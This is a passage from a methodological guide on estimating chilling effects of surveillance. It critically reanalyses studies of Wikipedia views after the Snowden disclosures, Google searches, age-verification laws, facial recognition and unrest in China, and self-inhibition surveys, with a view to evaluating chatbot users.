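where ρ (rho) measures how much carries over. Positive autocorrelation makes 32 months contain less information than 32 independent observations would. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth roughly 11 when estimating an average. Standard errors that ignore this are usually too small, and ordinary ups and downs can then pass for real effects.

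The Prais–Winsten method, which Penney used, estimates ρ from the data, subtracts ρ times the previous month's value from each month's value, and fits the regression to what remains. He applied it to the 30 articles he considered most sensitive after removing one outlier, ammonium nitrate. Correcting for autocorrelation made little difference for these articles. It reduced the estimated drop in views in June 2013 from 225,867 (26 per cent) to 219,626 (25 per cent) and raised the standard error from about 56,000 to about 66,000.

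### Did sensitive articles fall further than others?

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in June 2013, measured by the same method. Fear of the NSA is not a plausible explanation for people reading less about subjects such as football. Penney therefore subtracted this 15 per cent from the roughly 25 per cent lost by the 47 articles, which leaves about 10 percentage points as a possible chilling effect. This is a much better estimate than a quarter or a third.

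He also built two comparison groups from the same government keyword list. One contained articles on domestic security, such as the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, and the other contained articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and airports. He reasoned that these articles would attract similar readers without worrying them. After he removed two outliers, views of the security articles fell by 90,921 in June, a little over 19 per cent. The paper's text calls this drop not statistically significant, but its table gives p = 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard.

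Once corrected for autocorrelation, the security estimate shrinks to 28,516 views, or 7 per cent, and is no longer significant. It appears as a drop in the text but has no minus sign in the table, which would make it a rise. The correction should mainly change the standard error, so an estimate that loses two thirds of its size or changes sign is too unstable to use as a benchmark.

Penney concludes that the terrorism articles suffered a chilling effect because their page views fell significantly and, in his reading, those of the other articles did not. This does not establish that the groups differed, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Establishing that would require a test of the difference itself, which the paper does not include.

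Its standard errors allow a rough calculation, which uses the uncorrected estimates, treats the groups as independent and expresses each fall as a percentage of May's expected views. Views of the 30 sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent.

| Comparison | Its fall in June 2013 | Extra fall in sensitive articles | Rough 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points | −3 to 26 |
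| 23 security articles | 19% | 7 points | −12 to 26 |
| 34 infrastructure articles | 2% | 24 points | 5 to 44 |

Only the comparison with infrastructure has an interval that excludes zero. Using the corrected estimates and treating the security figure as a drop, the gap to the security articles is 18 points, with an interval from about −6 to 42. Fear of surveillance may well have reduced reading, but these data are compatible with anything from no extra loss to a large one. A proper test would estimate the difference directly, in one regression covering both groups. Changes common to both groups, such as those caused by school holidays, would then cancel out, and the interval might be narrower.

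The infrastructure articles also make a poor counterfactual. Before the June disclosures, their views had been falling by about 11,000 a month, while views of the sensitive articles had been rising by about 26,000. Because the two groups were already moving in opposite directions, a difference between them after June is hard to attribute to the disclosures.

### Boston, summer and mobile phones

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015, and Penney's work became evidence in the case. The Department of Justice hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to challenge it. Each man was writing for one side of the lawsuit, but their exchange is an unusually thorough public test of a chilling-effect study.

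Salzberg's main objection, in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), is that the decline began too early. Total views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013 and were falling in May, before the public had heard of Snowden. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, and people presumably read more about terrorism for a while and then lost interest. Salzberg also found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and only two had it in May.

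This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because one busy news month can set the peak for a noisy series, so a genuine drop in June need not leave a peak in May. In addition, 37 of the articles peaked in the 17 months before the disclosures and only 11 in the 15 months after them. If nothing had changed, and peaks were equally likely in any month, the split would have been about 25 to 23. Salzberg's own numbers therefore suggest that readership did fall at some point, though they don't show when or why.

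Another of his criticisms is mistaken. He says that about 95 per cent of the monthly totals should lie within the model's 95 per cent confidence band, but only half do. A confidence band for a fitted line describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual months can fall well outside it.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answers that Salzberg chose the wrong articles. Salzberg had plotted the four with the most views, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which the raters considered among the least sensitive. The four most sensitive were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. According to Penney, views of all four rose until June 2013, fell abruptly and then kept falling.

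People would also look up those subjects after a bombing. The ammonium nitrate article had 138,363 views in April 2013, against an average of 49,316 in March and May. Penney replaced April's figure with that average and still found a drop in June. Salzberg (2019) objects in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that the April figure was correct, and that the guidance Penney cites recommends such replacements only for errors. Penney's substitution is a reasonable check on whether one spike drives the result. But it cannot distinguish fear from fading interest, because both would reduce views of the same articles in the same weeks.

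Penney also compared models that put the break in March, April, May or June. He left out one month at a time, fitted each model to the rest and measured how well it predicted the missing month. The June model predicted best. Salzberg replies that this procedure is unsuitable when neighbouring months are related, and that he never proposed a single break in April. His point was that every model Penney compared had one break and no term for the bombing, the season or anything else, so the best of them can still be wrong.

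The Boston bombing in April 2013 came close to the end of the earlier line, so a spike in views that month would raise the line's extension into June and make the drop look larger. Given how the line is fitted, about 21 per cent of any extra views in April end up in the estimated drop. If the bombing brought the 47 articles 500,000 extra views that month, it would account for about 107,000 of the estimated June drop of 693,617, or 15 per cent. Extra views in May would add to this. The bombing probably inflated the result, but a brief surge of interest is unlikely to have produced all of it.

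Seasonal changes are a harder problem. A Wikimedia employee testified that English Wikipedia has "a bit of a dip during the summer", when students are away. In Penney's regression, the line before the event ends in spring and the line after it begins in summer, so the estimated effect includes the ordinary summer dip. According to Salzberg, Penney replied that he had more than a year of data on each side of the event and saw no reason to expect large seasonal effects. Salzberg found statistically significant seasonal changes in the same data. More than a year of data makes a seasonal adjustment possible, but the evaluator still has to make it, for example by adding a term for each calendar month or quarter. Subtracting the fall in traffic across Wikipedia should remove much of the problem, unless students are especially likely to read about terrorism.

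Readers were also moving to their phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, points out that the study counted only desktop views. Salzberg calculated that mobile devices accounted for about 12 per cent of English Wikipedia's views in January 2012 and 32 per cent in August 2014. The desktop share therefore fell from 88 to 68 per cent, or by roughly 0.8 per cent a month. Excluding the Hamas article, views after June 2013 fell by about 1.1 per cent a month from their new level. If the terrorism articles followed the site as a whole, the move to phones could account for about three quarters of that decline, and total readership would have been almost flat. That part of the decline would be displacement, because those people were still reading the articles.

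A gradual shift cannot explain a sudden drop, however. The shift was also under way before June, when desktop views were rising, so growth still seems to have stopped around that time. The total for English Wikipedia covers every platform, so it is not directly comparable with desktop views. If English Wikipedia's desktop traffic fell by more than 15 per cent in June, the remaining 10 per cent would shrink further.

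Salzberg extended the series to November 2018, with a gap from September 2014 to June 2015. According to Salzberg, Penney objected that the later figures included mobile readers and the earlier ones did not. Salzberg then scaled up the earlier figures, using a correction he calls rough, and found no downward trend after June 2013. Views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level, with peaks around major terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe. This counts against a permanent fall in readership, but it does not prove that fear had gone, because the attacks would have drawn readers even if fear was keeping others away.

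Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia probably fell in June 2013 by somewhat more than reading in general, perhaps by a tenth, and fear may have caused some of the drop. The evidence for a chilling effect lasting more than a year is poor.

Even a perfectly measured drop would show only that people responded to the month's news as a whole. The first stories covered phone records as well as PRISM, and more followed throughout the summer. Salzberg notes that the data are not enough to link the drop to the particular programme at issue in the lawsuit. An evaluator of a chatbot would face the same difficulty, since a fall in questions after a report about one company's monitoring may reflect what users now believe about every company's monitoring.

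### A week in Milwaukee and a lottery in Oregon

The dispute over emergency calls in Milwaukee also depended on the data at the end of a time series. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) compared 911 calls before and after a newspaper exposed the beating of Frank Jude, and estimated a loss of about 22,200 calls.

In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob (2020) reanalysed Desmond and colleagues' data and found that their result depended on the final week of data, 47 weeks after the story, when the number of calls was an extreme outlier. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant effect. Models focused on the weeks around the story showed no decline either, and the raw counts were stable. Desmond and colleagues published a reply defending their finding.

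Zoorob's criticism is damaging because the odd week came at the end of the series, like July 2014 in the Wikipedia data. There it could tilt the whole fitted line, which would also change the estimate for the weeks just after the story. A newspaper reader who lost faith in the police should have stopped calling soon after reading about Jude, so if the evidence for that comes from a single week nearly a year later, something is wrong with the model or the data. Some people may still have been deterred. Ang and colleagues found a sharp fall in calls per gunshot after George Floyd's murder, which suggests that such effects can occur, at least after an exceptionally shocking case.

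Arguments of this kind are hard to settle because researchers rarely know the true effect. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) examines a case where they do. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Because the winners were chosen at random, comparing them with the losers gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect. Baicker and Svoronos found that an evaluator using an interrupted time series without this comparison would have concluded that there was a large, statistically significant effect in the wrong direction.

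Oregon is only one case, and health insurance is very different from chatbots, so it does not follow that the design usually gets the sign wrong. But the design can get the sign wrong and still produce a small p-value, because the p-value measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no effect and the rest of the model were correct. It does not account for the possibility that the old trend would have changed anyway. For example, people often apply for help when things are unusually bad, then improve whether or not they get it. Similarly, interest in a subject can surge when it is in the news and then decline without fear causing the decline.

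### When to trust the design

The event needs a clear date, and people should learn of it quickly. Snowden's disclosures largely meet both conditions. The Florida arrest is harder to use because the news spread over several days, about a month after news of the San Francisco case. An evaluator could use daily counts and leave out the days when the news was spreading. *Interrupted Time Series*, a textbook chapter that draws its list of threats from Baicker and Svoronos, warns about delayed effects, other events at the same time, and interventions that are later withdrawn. If a chatbot company announces police referrals in March and drops them in June, there are two interruptions, and a model that includes only one will mix their effects.

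The series before the event should be long and reasonably steady. With two or three full years of data, the evaluator can estimate seasonal patterns, and a trend that has held for years predicts the next month more reliably than one that has held for seventeen months. Few chatbots have been stable for that long, because companies release new models, change prices and rewrite warnings. Any of these changes can shift the counts, so the evaluator needs a dated list of them and shouldn't use the design if one coincides with the event.

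The scope of the count must also stay the same. The readers in Penney's study changed devices, and chatbot users can move between a website, a phone app and other companies' software that runs on the same model. If there is a reliable count of opportunities, the evaluator should fit the lines to the rate per opportunity instead of the raw count.

To check whether the result is robust, the evaluator can drop each month and each topic in turn and see whether the sign or approximate size changes. The June drop on Wikipedia passes this test, but the lasting effect does not. The evaluator can also rerun the regression as if the event had happened on other dates. If it finds equally large "effects" in months without any news, the effect in the month of the event is little evidence that the event changed behaviour. The evaluator should choose the topics, dates and outlier rule before looking at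 the counts, since each of these choices affected Penney's results.

A comparison series makes the design much stronger, as long as the evaluator directly tests the difference between the two series. *Methodological Progress Note Interrupted Time Series*, a guide based on hospital research, explains that a well-chosen control can account for seasons and other influences that change over time. The control can be a separate group, or an outcome in the same group that the event should not affect, such as how often the same chatbot users ask about cooking in the same weeks.

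An interrupted time series without a comparison series is most convincing when the drop is immediate and far larger than the usual variation, and when no other explanation fits the date. A news story that deters 7 per cent of users from asking about a medicine will rarely produce such a clear drop.

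## Natural experiments with a comparison group

In the invented medicine example, the estimate of 1,000 expected questions came from a neighbouring country where the press had ignored the story. An evaluator can make the same kind of comparison whenever an event or rule that no researcher set up affects some people, places or topics and not others. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Examples include a leak of secret documents, a change in a company's privacy policy, and a law that only some American states pass, such as one limiting non-disclosure agreements.

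### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose an index of sensitive searches falls from 100 to 88 after a story about surveillance, while neutral searches fall from 100 to 95. A before-and-after comparison would blame the story for all 12 points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group:

effect = (88 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −12 + 5 = −7.

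The counterfactual is 95, because sensitive searches would have lost 5 points if they had followed the neutral ones. A regression gives the same answer:

Y = a + b × sensitive + c × after + d × (sensitive × after) + error.

"Sensitive" is 1 for sensitive searches and 0 for neutral ones, and "after" is 1 once the story has run and 0 before. The starting level of neutral searches is a (100), the gap between the groups before the story is b (0), the change both groups share is c (−5), and the effect of the story on sensitive searches is d (−7). The regression also gives a standard error for d, and researchers can add other variables to the regression.

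The estimate is right only if both kinds of search would have changed by the same amount without the story, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. An evaluator can check whether the two groups moved together before the story. If sensitive searches had gone from 104 to 102 to 100 in the preceding months while neutral ones stayed at 100, about 2 of the 7 points would probably have disappeared anyway. The evaluator can also rerun the analysis for a date without news, known as a placebo date. Neither check rules out something else that affected only the sensitive searches in the same week as the story.

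The assumption also depends on the scale. If sensitive searches fall from 40 to 35 and neutral ones from 100 to 95, both fall by 5, so the estimated effect is zero in counts. In percentages, sensitive searches fell by 12.5% and neutral ones by 5%. Percentages usually make more sense when the groups differ greatly in size, because a growing user base multiplies both counts. Researchers should also choose the scale before seeing the results.

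### Searches that might mean trouble

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker applied this method to Google searches around the Snowden disclosures. According to Vice, Alex Marthews, who headed a digital advocacy group, had predicted an effect, but Catherine Tucker, an MIT professor, had not expected one.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (April 2015 revision) tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list that Penney used for his Wikipedia study, Google's 50 top searches of 2013, and a list of embarrassing subjects that people at a start-up centre compiled. Nearly 6,000 people recruited online each rated one term from 1 to 5 on measures that included how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a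 friend. The Homeland Security terms averaged only 1.62 for trouble with the government, barely above the embarrassing terms' 1.59.

The search figures came from Google Trends, a public tool that reports an index instead of a count:

index = 100 × (the term's share of all searches that week ÷ its highest weekly share in the period).

The regression had a constant for each term, country and week, so a holiday that reduced all searches in a given week would not affect the result. The coefficients below are changes in index points after 6 June 2013, relative to terms that raters considered less risky.

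| Terms with an above-average risk of | All 11 countries | United States | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with the US government | −2.07 | −3.28 | −1.95 |
| Trouble with a friend | −0.43 | +0.35 (not significant) | −0.51 |

The data contain 161,876 observations, but the weekly values for a single term tend to move together. Marthews and Tucker therefore clustered their standard errors by term, which treats the 282 terms, rather than the weekly values, as independent. The 95 per cent interval for the American estimate still excludes zero, at roughly −4.0 to −2.6.

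They repeated the analysis for 2012 with a placebo date in early June and found nothing significant, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to explain the result. But the 2012 test cannot rule out the effects of events peculiar to 2013. The Boston Marathon bombing that April probably raised searches for terrorism before the disclosures, as it raised views of Wikipedia articles on the subject. A narrower analysis used only the five weeks on each side of 6 June, which leaves out the first two weeks after the bombing. In the United States, each extra point on the raters' full scale of government trouble went with a fall of 2.0 index points, compared with 2.2 over the whole year. The similar estimate is reassuring, although its interval now runs from about −3.9 to −0.1.

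The neutral terms are a weaker part of the design. Google compiled its list of top searches in December 2013, so a term that became popular because of an autumn event was more likely to be on it. Such terms would tend to rise after June whatever people thought of the NSA, and the sensitive terms would look worse by comparison. The 2012 placebo uses the same terms, so it would not detect this bias. The bias cannot explain the whole result, because the index for the riskier terms fell outright while the rest rose only slightly. A list compiled before June would have avoided the problem.

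The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tucker's summary of the early results, in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, puts the American fall at around 5 per cent. The 2015 revision gives roughly 10 per cent across all eleven countries, but a fall of 2.07 points from the average index of 13.3 would be nearly 16 per cent. The 10 per cent figure could still be right if the riskier terms started from a higher average. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter by Marthews and Tucker, argues that such research lets policymakers move on from asking whether surveillance chills behaviour to deciding what to do about it. The evidence that sensitive searches fell is fairly good, but it gives policymakers little idea of how many searches people stopped making.

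### Why Google Trends figures are fragile

Suppose people type a term in 2 of every 100,000 searches in a normal week and 4 of every 100,000 in its busiest week. The index sets the busiest week to 100, so a normal week scores 50. If fear removes a tenth of the normal searches, the index falls 5 points, to 45. Suppose a film with the same name then comes out in December, and for one week the share reaches 20 in 100,000. The index rescales all the earlier weeks against that new peak, so a normal week scores 10 and the same drop in searches lowers the index by only 1 point. A study that averages points across hundreds of terms therefore gives little weight to any term that had one week far busier than the rest.

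Like a topic's share of chatbot conversations, the index also falls when people search more for other things, such as a World Cup. Google works from a sample, so the figures for rare terms are noisy and can change from one download to the next. IZA World of Labor, a research summary service, criticises Google for not publishing versions of its method or describing it adequately. It also says that Google cannot always locate users correctly and that the meaning of keywords varies over time and between regions. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) provides code for building data sets that go beyond what the tool offers by default. As with Stack Overflow's counts, an evaluator should keep dated copies of the data, and should also record the exact settings used.

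All this applies to another natural experiment, which Google created in March 2012 when it began to combine what it knew about each user across its services. This made searching less anonymous. Over the next month or two, searches for 21 sensitive terms fell by 3 to 7 per cent relative to popular neutral ones, with the largest fall for health. The fall did not differ measurably between American states with many privacy laws and those with few, although one might expect people who care more about privacy to react more strongly.

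The effect is in the same direction as the one Marthews and Tucker found, and the Boston bombing cannot explain it because the event studied here was unconnected with terrorism. But the neutral terms included "Netflix", "iPhone" and, in an election year, "Obama". There were unrelated reasons for interest in these terms to change, so parallel trends are hard to assume. Some of the sensitive terms also have innocent meanings, such as "escort", which can mean a Ford car, "cutting" and "coming out".

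### A synthetic Louisiana

On 1 January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to check that visitors were adults. Other states followed at different times. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, a preprint by Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), uses Google Trends to study searches for Pornhub, which complied with the Louisiana law, and for XVideos, a Czech site that ignored it. It also covers searches for "porn" and for "VPN", a service that can make a user appear to be somewhere else.

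No single state is an obvious match for Louisiana, so they built one. The synthetic control method takes a weighted average of other states and chooses the weights so that the average follows the exposed state as closely as possible before the event. It minimises

Σ v × (Louisiana's index − Σ w × each other state's index)²,

where the outer sum runs over the weeks before the law and the inner one over the other states. Each w is a state's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, while v lets some weeks count for more than others. For Pornhub searches, synthetic Louisiana was about 31 per cent Alabama, 16 per cent Oklahoma, 15 per cent Maryland, 15 per cent Illinois and 13 per cent Delaware, with small amounts of five other states. The effect is the average gap between the real and the synthetic state after the law.

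Instead of parallel trends, the method makes the related assumption that states which moved together for a year would have continued to do so. An evaluator can see how good the match was, but a close match can come from fitting chance fluctuations, especially with many states and few weeks.

After the law took effect, searches for Pornhub in Louisiana were 35 points below the synthetic state, and searches for XVideos were 24 points above it. Whether the difference in searches for "VPN" was statistically significant depended on the test. One method gave a p-value of 0.58. Another, which treats each of the other states in turn as if it had passed the law and ranks the resulting gaps, gave a p-value below 0.05.

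For all the states together, Lang and colleagues used a generalised version that allows for laws starting on different dates. It estimates the ups and downs shared by the unexposed states, works out how strongly each exposed state followed them before its law, and projects that relationship forward. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 per cent. Searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 per cent, for "VPN" by 23.6 per cent and for "porn" by 4.3 per cent. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same figures for the two sites and for VPNs.

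### Reporting 3,200 answers

Researchers who can choose the start date, the statistical method and the length of the follow-up can choose the result, even without meaning to. Lang and colleagues limited this risk by preregistering their hypotheses and main analysis, or publishing them in advance. They then ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the estimate under many combinations of reasonable choices. They varied the start of the data, the kind of identity check, the follow-up period, the statistical method, and whether they dated each law from its passage or from when it took effect. This produced 800 estimates for each search term, or 3,200 in all.

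The effect was in the predicted direction in 98 per cent of the estimates for Pornhub, 98.6 per cent for XVideos, 80.9 per cent for "VPN" and 100 per cent for "porn". All the exceptions were estimates that used the date the law was passed, which might be months before anyone had to show identification. The VPN result therefore depends on the choice of date, which would not be visible from a single headline figure.

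The 3,200 estimates are not independent, because they reuse the same searches. If Google changed its index during the period, they could all be wrong. Lang and colleagues also changed their plan after preregistering it. The original plan, from May 2023, covered a wider set of search terms that included "TikTok" and "Tor". They later reduced the set to four terms, dropped a planned placebo analysis as too unwieldy, and cut the data period short to publish before a Supreme Court ruling. They listed these changes in an appendix.

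### Fear, inconvenience or a blocked website

Most of the 51 per cent fall in searches for Pornhub probably reflects the site's withdrawal from nearly every state that followed Louisiana, rather than a chilling effect. People have little reason to search for a site they cannot open. Louisiana is more informative because Pornhub stayed available there, and the state's system disclosed to it only whether a visitor was an adult. Searches there still fell sharply. Some adults may have feared leaving a record, and others may have found a rival site easier. Any drop in children's searches is an intended effect of the law rather than a chilling effect, but Google Trends does not separate searches by age. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that the laws may do more to obstruct adults than to stop minors, who are good at using VPNs.

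The rise in searches for XVideos allows a rough correction for users who switched sites. Pornhub used to attract about three times as many searches as XVideos. If XVideos started with 100 searches and Pornhub with 300, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. The net loss is 105, about two thirds of Pornhub's loss. This still overestimates the number of people who gave up, because the two sites have only about 40 per cent of the market and some users will have gone to others.

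Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Lang and colleagues found worldwide correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos between the Google index and estimated traffic, but a law can change that relationship. Companies that complied have reported losing 80 per cent or more of their traffic, far more than the fall in searches, perhaps because people kept searching for a site but gave up when it asked for identification. An evaluator who relied on searches alone would miss these people.

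### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied an AI system directly. They asked whether Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition software in response to unrest, and whether the software then reduces unrest. Their unrest data came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. It contained 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020, classified as protests, demands (for a change of policy, for example) or threats (such as threats to boycott). Only about a quarter were protests.

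They matched these with government purchasing records and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI. This identified 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security bodies. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The main analysis compares prefectures, local areas below the province level, from one quarter to the next.

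The first regression estimates how purchases respond to unrest:

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effects + quarter effects + local controls + error.

The prefecture effects remove lasting differences between places, and the quarter effects remove changes common to the whole country. Beraja and colleagues measured both variables in standard deviations and estimated β at 0.20. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest and rose much more in the quarter after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

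Something else could still drive both. A factory closure might cause protests and also bring in a new police chief who likes technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that changes unrest but affects purchases only through unrest. In the simplest case,

effect of unrest on purchases = effect of weather on purchases ÷ effect of weather on unrest.

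To use invented figures, if some kind of weather raised unrest by 0.50 standard deviations and later purchases by 0.19, the effect would be 0.19 ÷ 0.50 = 0.38. For the actual instrument, the researchers let 18 weather measurements combine with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, to select the useful ones. The top predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

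This gave an estimate of 0.377, almost twice the simple one. But the method splits the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random seeds, the median estimate was only 0.241. Unrest probably does lead to purchases, but 0.241 is the better estimate of how many. The instrument would fail if bad weather affected purchases other than through unrest, such as by damaging the local economy. Controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference.

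### Does the software reduce unrest?

Comparing places that have more facial recognition with places that have less would be misleading, because governments buy it where there is trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more of the software:

unrest = β1 × AI stock + β2 × weather + β3 × (weather × AI stock) + prefecture and quarter effects + local controls + error.

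"AI stock" is the total bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is how much unrest the selected weather variables predict. With only local income as a control, β2 was 0.918 and β3 was −0.227. Weather that would raise unrest by 0.918 standard deviations in a place with an average AI stock therefore raised it by 0.691, a quarter less, in a place with a stock one standard deviation higher. This estimate of β3 was just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. With all the controls, β3 was −0.266 and significant, and the reduction was 28 per cent. The interval for that reduction is wide, roughly 2 to 54 per cent if β2 is treated as known.

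β3 is easy to mistake for the overall effect on unrest, which is β1 + β3 × weather. Weather is measured from its average, so across all quarters the second term cancels and only β1 remains. β1 was −0.008 in the first version and −0.002, which is not significant, with all the controls. Taken literally, places with more facial recognition had almost the same amount of unrest overall, but it depended less on the weather. A real reduction might be hidden, because governments buy more software where they expect trouble, which would push β1 upwards. But the regression gives no reliable count of missing protests, and the paper's abstract goes too far in stating that AI purchases suppress subsequent unrest.

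The software appeared to work better with high-resolution cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in the two combined reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about 60 per cent, whereas cameras without the software had no such effect. In average weather, though, places with more of both had more unrest.

Only the weather varied by chance in this design. Governments chose how much AI to buy, so places that bought more may also differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several of these possible differences. Neither past unrest nor local politicians' chances of promotion changed the response to weather. Controlling for police recruitment left β3 nearly the same.

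Their main placebo test replaced public-security contracts with AI contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. If well-run local governments bought more technology and also had less unrest, these contracts should show the same pattern. Their coefficient was −0.047 and not significant, compared with −0.266 for public security. As with Penney's Wikipedia articles, however, the two estimates need to be compared directly. If they are treated as independent, which is only roughly right, the difference is −0.219, with an interval from about −0.47 to 0.03. Because that interval includes zero, the placebo supports the researchers' explanation but is not conclusive.

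### Four reasons for a missing protest

If facial recognition did reduce recorded unrest, there are several possible explanations, and only the first is a chilling effect. People may have stayed at home because they feared that a camera would identify them. The police may have used the software to arrest the organisers of the last protest, who still wanted to protest but could not organise another. Officers may have tracked suspects and stopped a gathering before it began. Or the protest may have gone ahead without any news report reaching the database.

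Beraja and colleagues mention that the software might work through identification, tracking and deterrence, but they have data only on events and not on people's reasons. Cameras without the software had no effect, which suggests that fear of visible cameras was not enough. That slightly favours arrests and prevention as the explanation, although residents may have known which cameras could recognise faces. After buying AI, police departments also hired fewer officers and put a larger share of the new ones at desks. Desk officers can help to identify suspects, so this is also compatible with arrests, but news that the police are identifying suspects could frighten other people.

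The researchers considered whether censorship could explain the fall in reported unrest. They cite earlier research which found that Chinese censors do not generally target news of local unrest, and they compared their counts with similar ones from sources such as Radio Free Asia. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, whereas censorship should have affected the most politically sensitive category most. These checks make selective censorship less likely, but better surveillance may still discourage witnesses and local reporters from describing unrest of any kind. An evaluator would then mistake a chilling effect on reporting for one on protest.

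To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need arrest records, attendance figures for each event and some evidence of what residents knew about the cameras. The unrest data end in 2020, so they provide little evidence about newer systems that can search video and text together. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### A German law and a weak result

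Maaß and colleagues found little self-censorship on Facebook after Germany introduced its hate-speech law, NetzDG. The law applied to social networks with more than two million users, so researchers could compare what people wrote before and after it, or in Germany and elsewhere. The result is plausible because the law put its obligations on companies and gave ordinary users little new to fear. However, people who were nervous about commenting on public pages may never have done so.

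A study compared Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria, who speak the same language but were not subject to the German law. It found that hateful language became less intense in Germany. Users may have moderated their language, or Twitter may have removed the worst posts. If the missing posts were illegal, the law worked as intended. To detect a chilling effect, researchers would have to look for harsh but lawful opinions that users themselves held back.

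### When the comparison group is exposed too

Difference-in-differences measures the effect on the exposed group minus any effect on the comparison group. In the first example, neutral searches fell by 5 points. Suppose the surveillance story caused 3 of those points by making people use the search engine less for everything. Without the story, sensitive searches would have fallen only to 98, so the true effect on them is −10. The estimate of −7 is too small because it subtracts those 3 points as if they were an ordinary change.

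The estimate is too large if people replace the behaviour they stop with one in the comparison group. If five people search for "healthy diet" instead of "eating disorder", sensitive searches lose 5, neutral searches gain 5, and the estimate is −10, although only five searches have changed. VPNs can also inflate a comparison of states, since a Texan who connects through California may appear in California's figures. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that people in states without an age-verification law may have changed their searches because of laws nearby.

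A comparison group that was also exposed to the event can make the effect look smaller than it was. Marthews and Tucker found a fall of 3.28 points in the United States after the Snowden disclosures and 1.95 points in the other ten countries. Using those countries as the comparison group would have put the American effect at −3.28 + 1.95 = −1.33 points. But the disclosures were international news, so people in those countries were exposed to them too. If the fall abroad was also a response to the disclosures, the comparison would have missed about 59 per cent of the American effect.

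News of a chatbot user's arrest can spread so widely that no unexposed group is left. An evaluator can then compare people who heard a lot about the case with people who heard little, or risky topics with safe ones. This estimates only the effect of the extra exposure, so if everyone became at least a little more cautious, it understates the total effect on the most exposed group.

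## Surveys: asking people what they avoid

Counts of emergency calls, searches and page views can show that people did less of something, but seldom why. In a survey, researchers can ask people their reasons, and can include people who have never opened a chatbot account. But they usually have nothing to check the answers against.

### "Rarely", "sometimes" and "always"

The most direct approach is to ask people how often the thought of surveillance has stopped them from doing something. The University of Zurich (2019) reported that this thought deterred 59 per cent of Swiss internet users from searching freely for information and 56 per cent from expressing opinions, interests or feelings. In the 2025 round of the same survey, 82 per cent of 1,078 internet users said it had deterred them, rarely or more often, from searching for sensitive topics (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025, *Trust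 and Concerns When Using the Internet in Switzerland 2025*).

The 82 per cent includes everyone who did not answer "never". Of all respondents, 70 per cent chose "rarely" or "sometimes", and only 12 per cent chose "often" or "always". Sampling error is about two points either way, so the choice of which answers to count affects the figure far more than the sample size does. The rise from 59 to 82 per cent is therefore evidence of growing fear only if both figures treat "rarely" the same way. Latzer and colleagues also changed the sample in 2023, from the whole population to internet users.

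An evaluator cannot convert words like "rarely" into a number of suppressed actions. Suppose one person wants to look up a sensitive subject 50 times a year and gives up twice, while another wants to only twice and gives up both times. The first would answer "rarely" and the second "always", but each has suppressed two searches. The evaluator would do better to ask how many times in the past month a person wanted to ask a chatbot about her health, how many of those questions she dropped, and why. The answers would be rough, but they would include the number of opportunities.

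*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports a survey of 898 German-speaking Swiss internet users that illustrates why opportunities to hold back matter. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), respondents put their self-inhibition at 2.44 for searching for sensitive information and 3.04 for expressing interests, feelings or opinions. The higher score may not mean that surveillance suppresses opinions more than searches, because 51 per cent of respondents felt no need to express opinions online and only 5 per cent felt a strong need, whereas 87 per cent felt a strong need to search for information there. People who never want to post an opinion have nothing to suppress, whatever score they give. Some of them may have lost interest in posting because they felt watched, but a survey taken once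 cannot distinguish them from people who were never interested.

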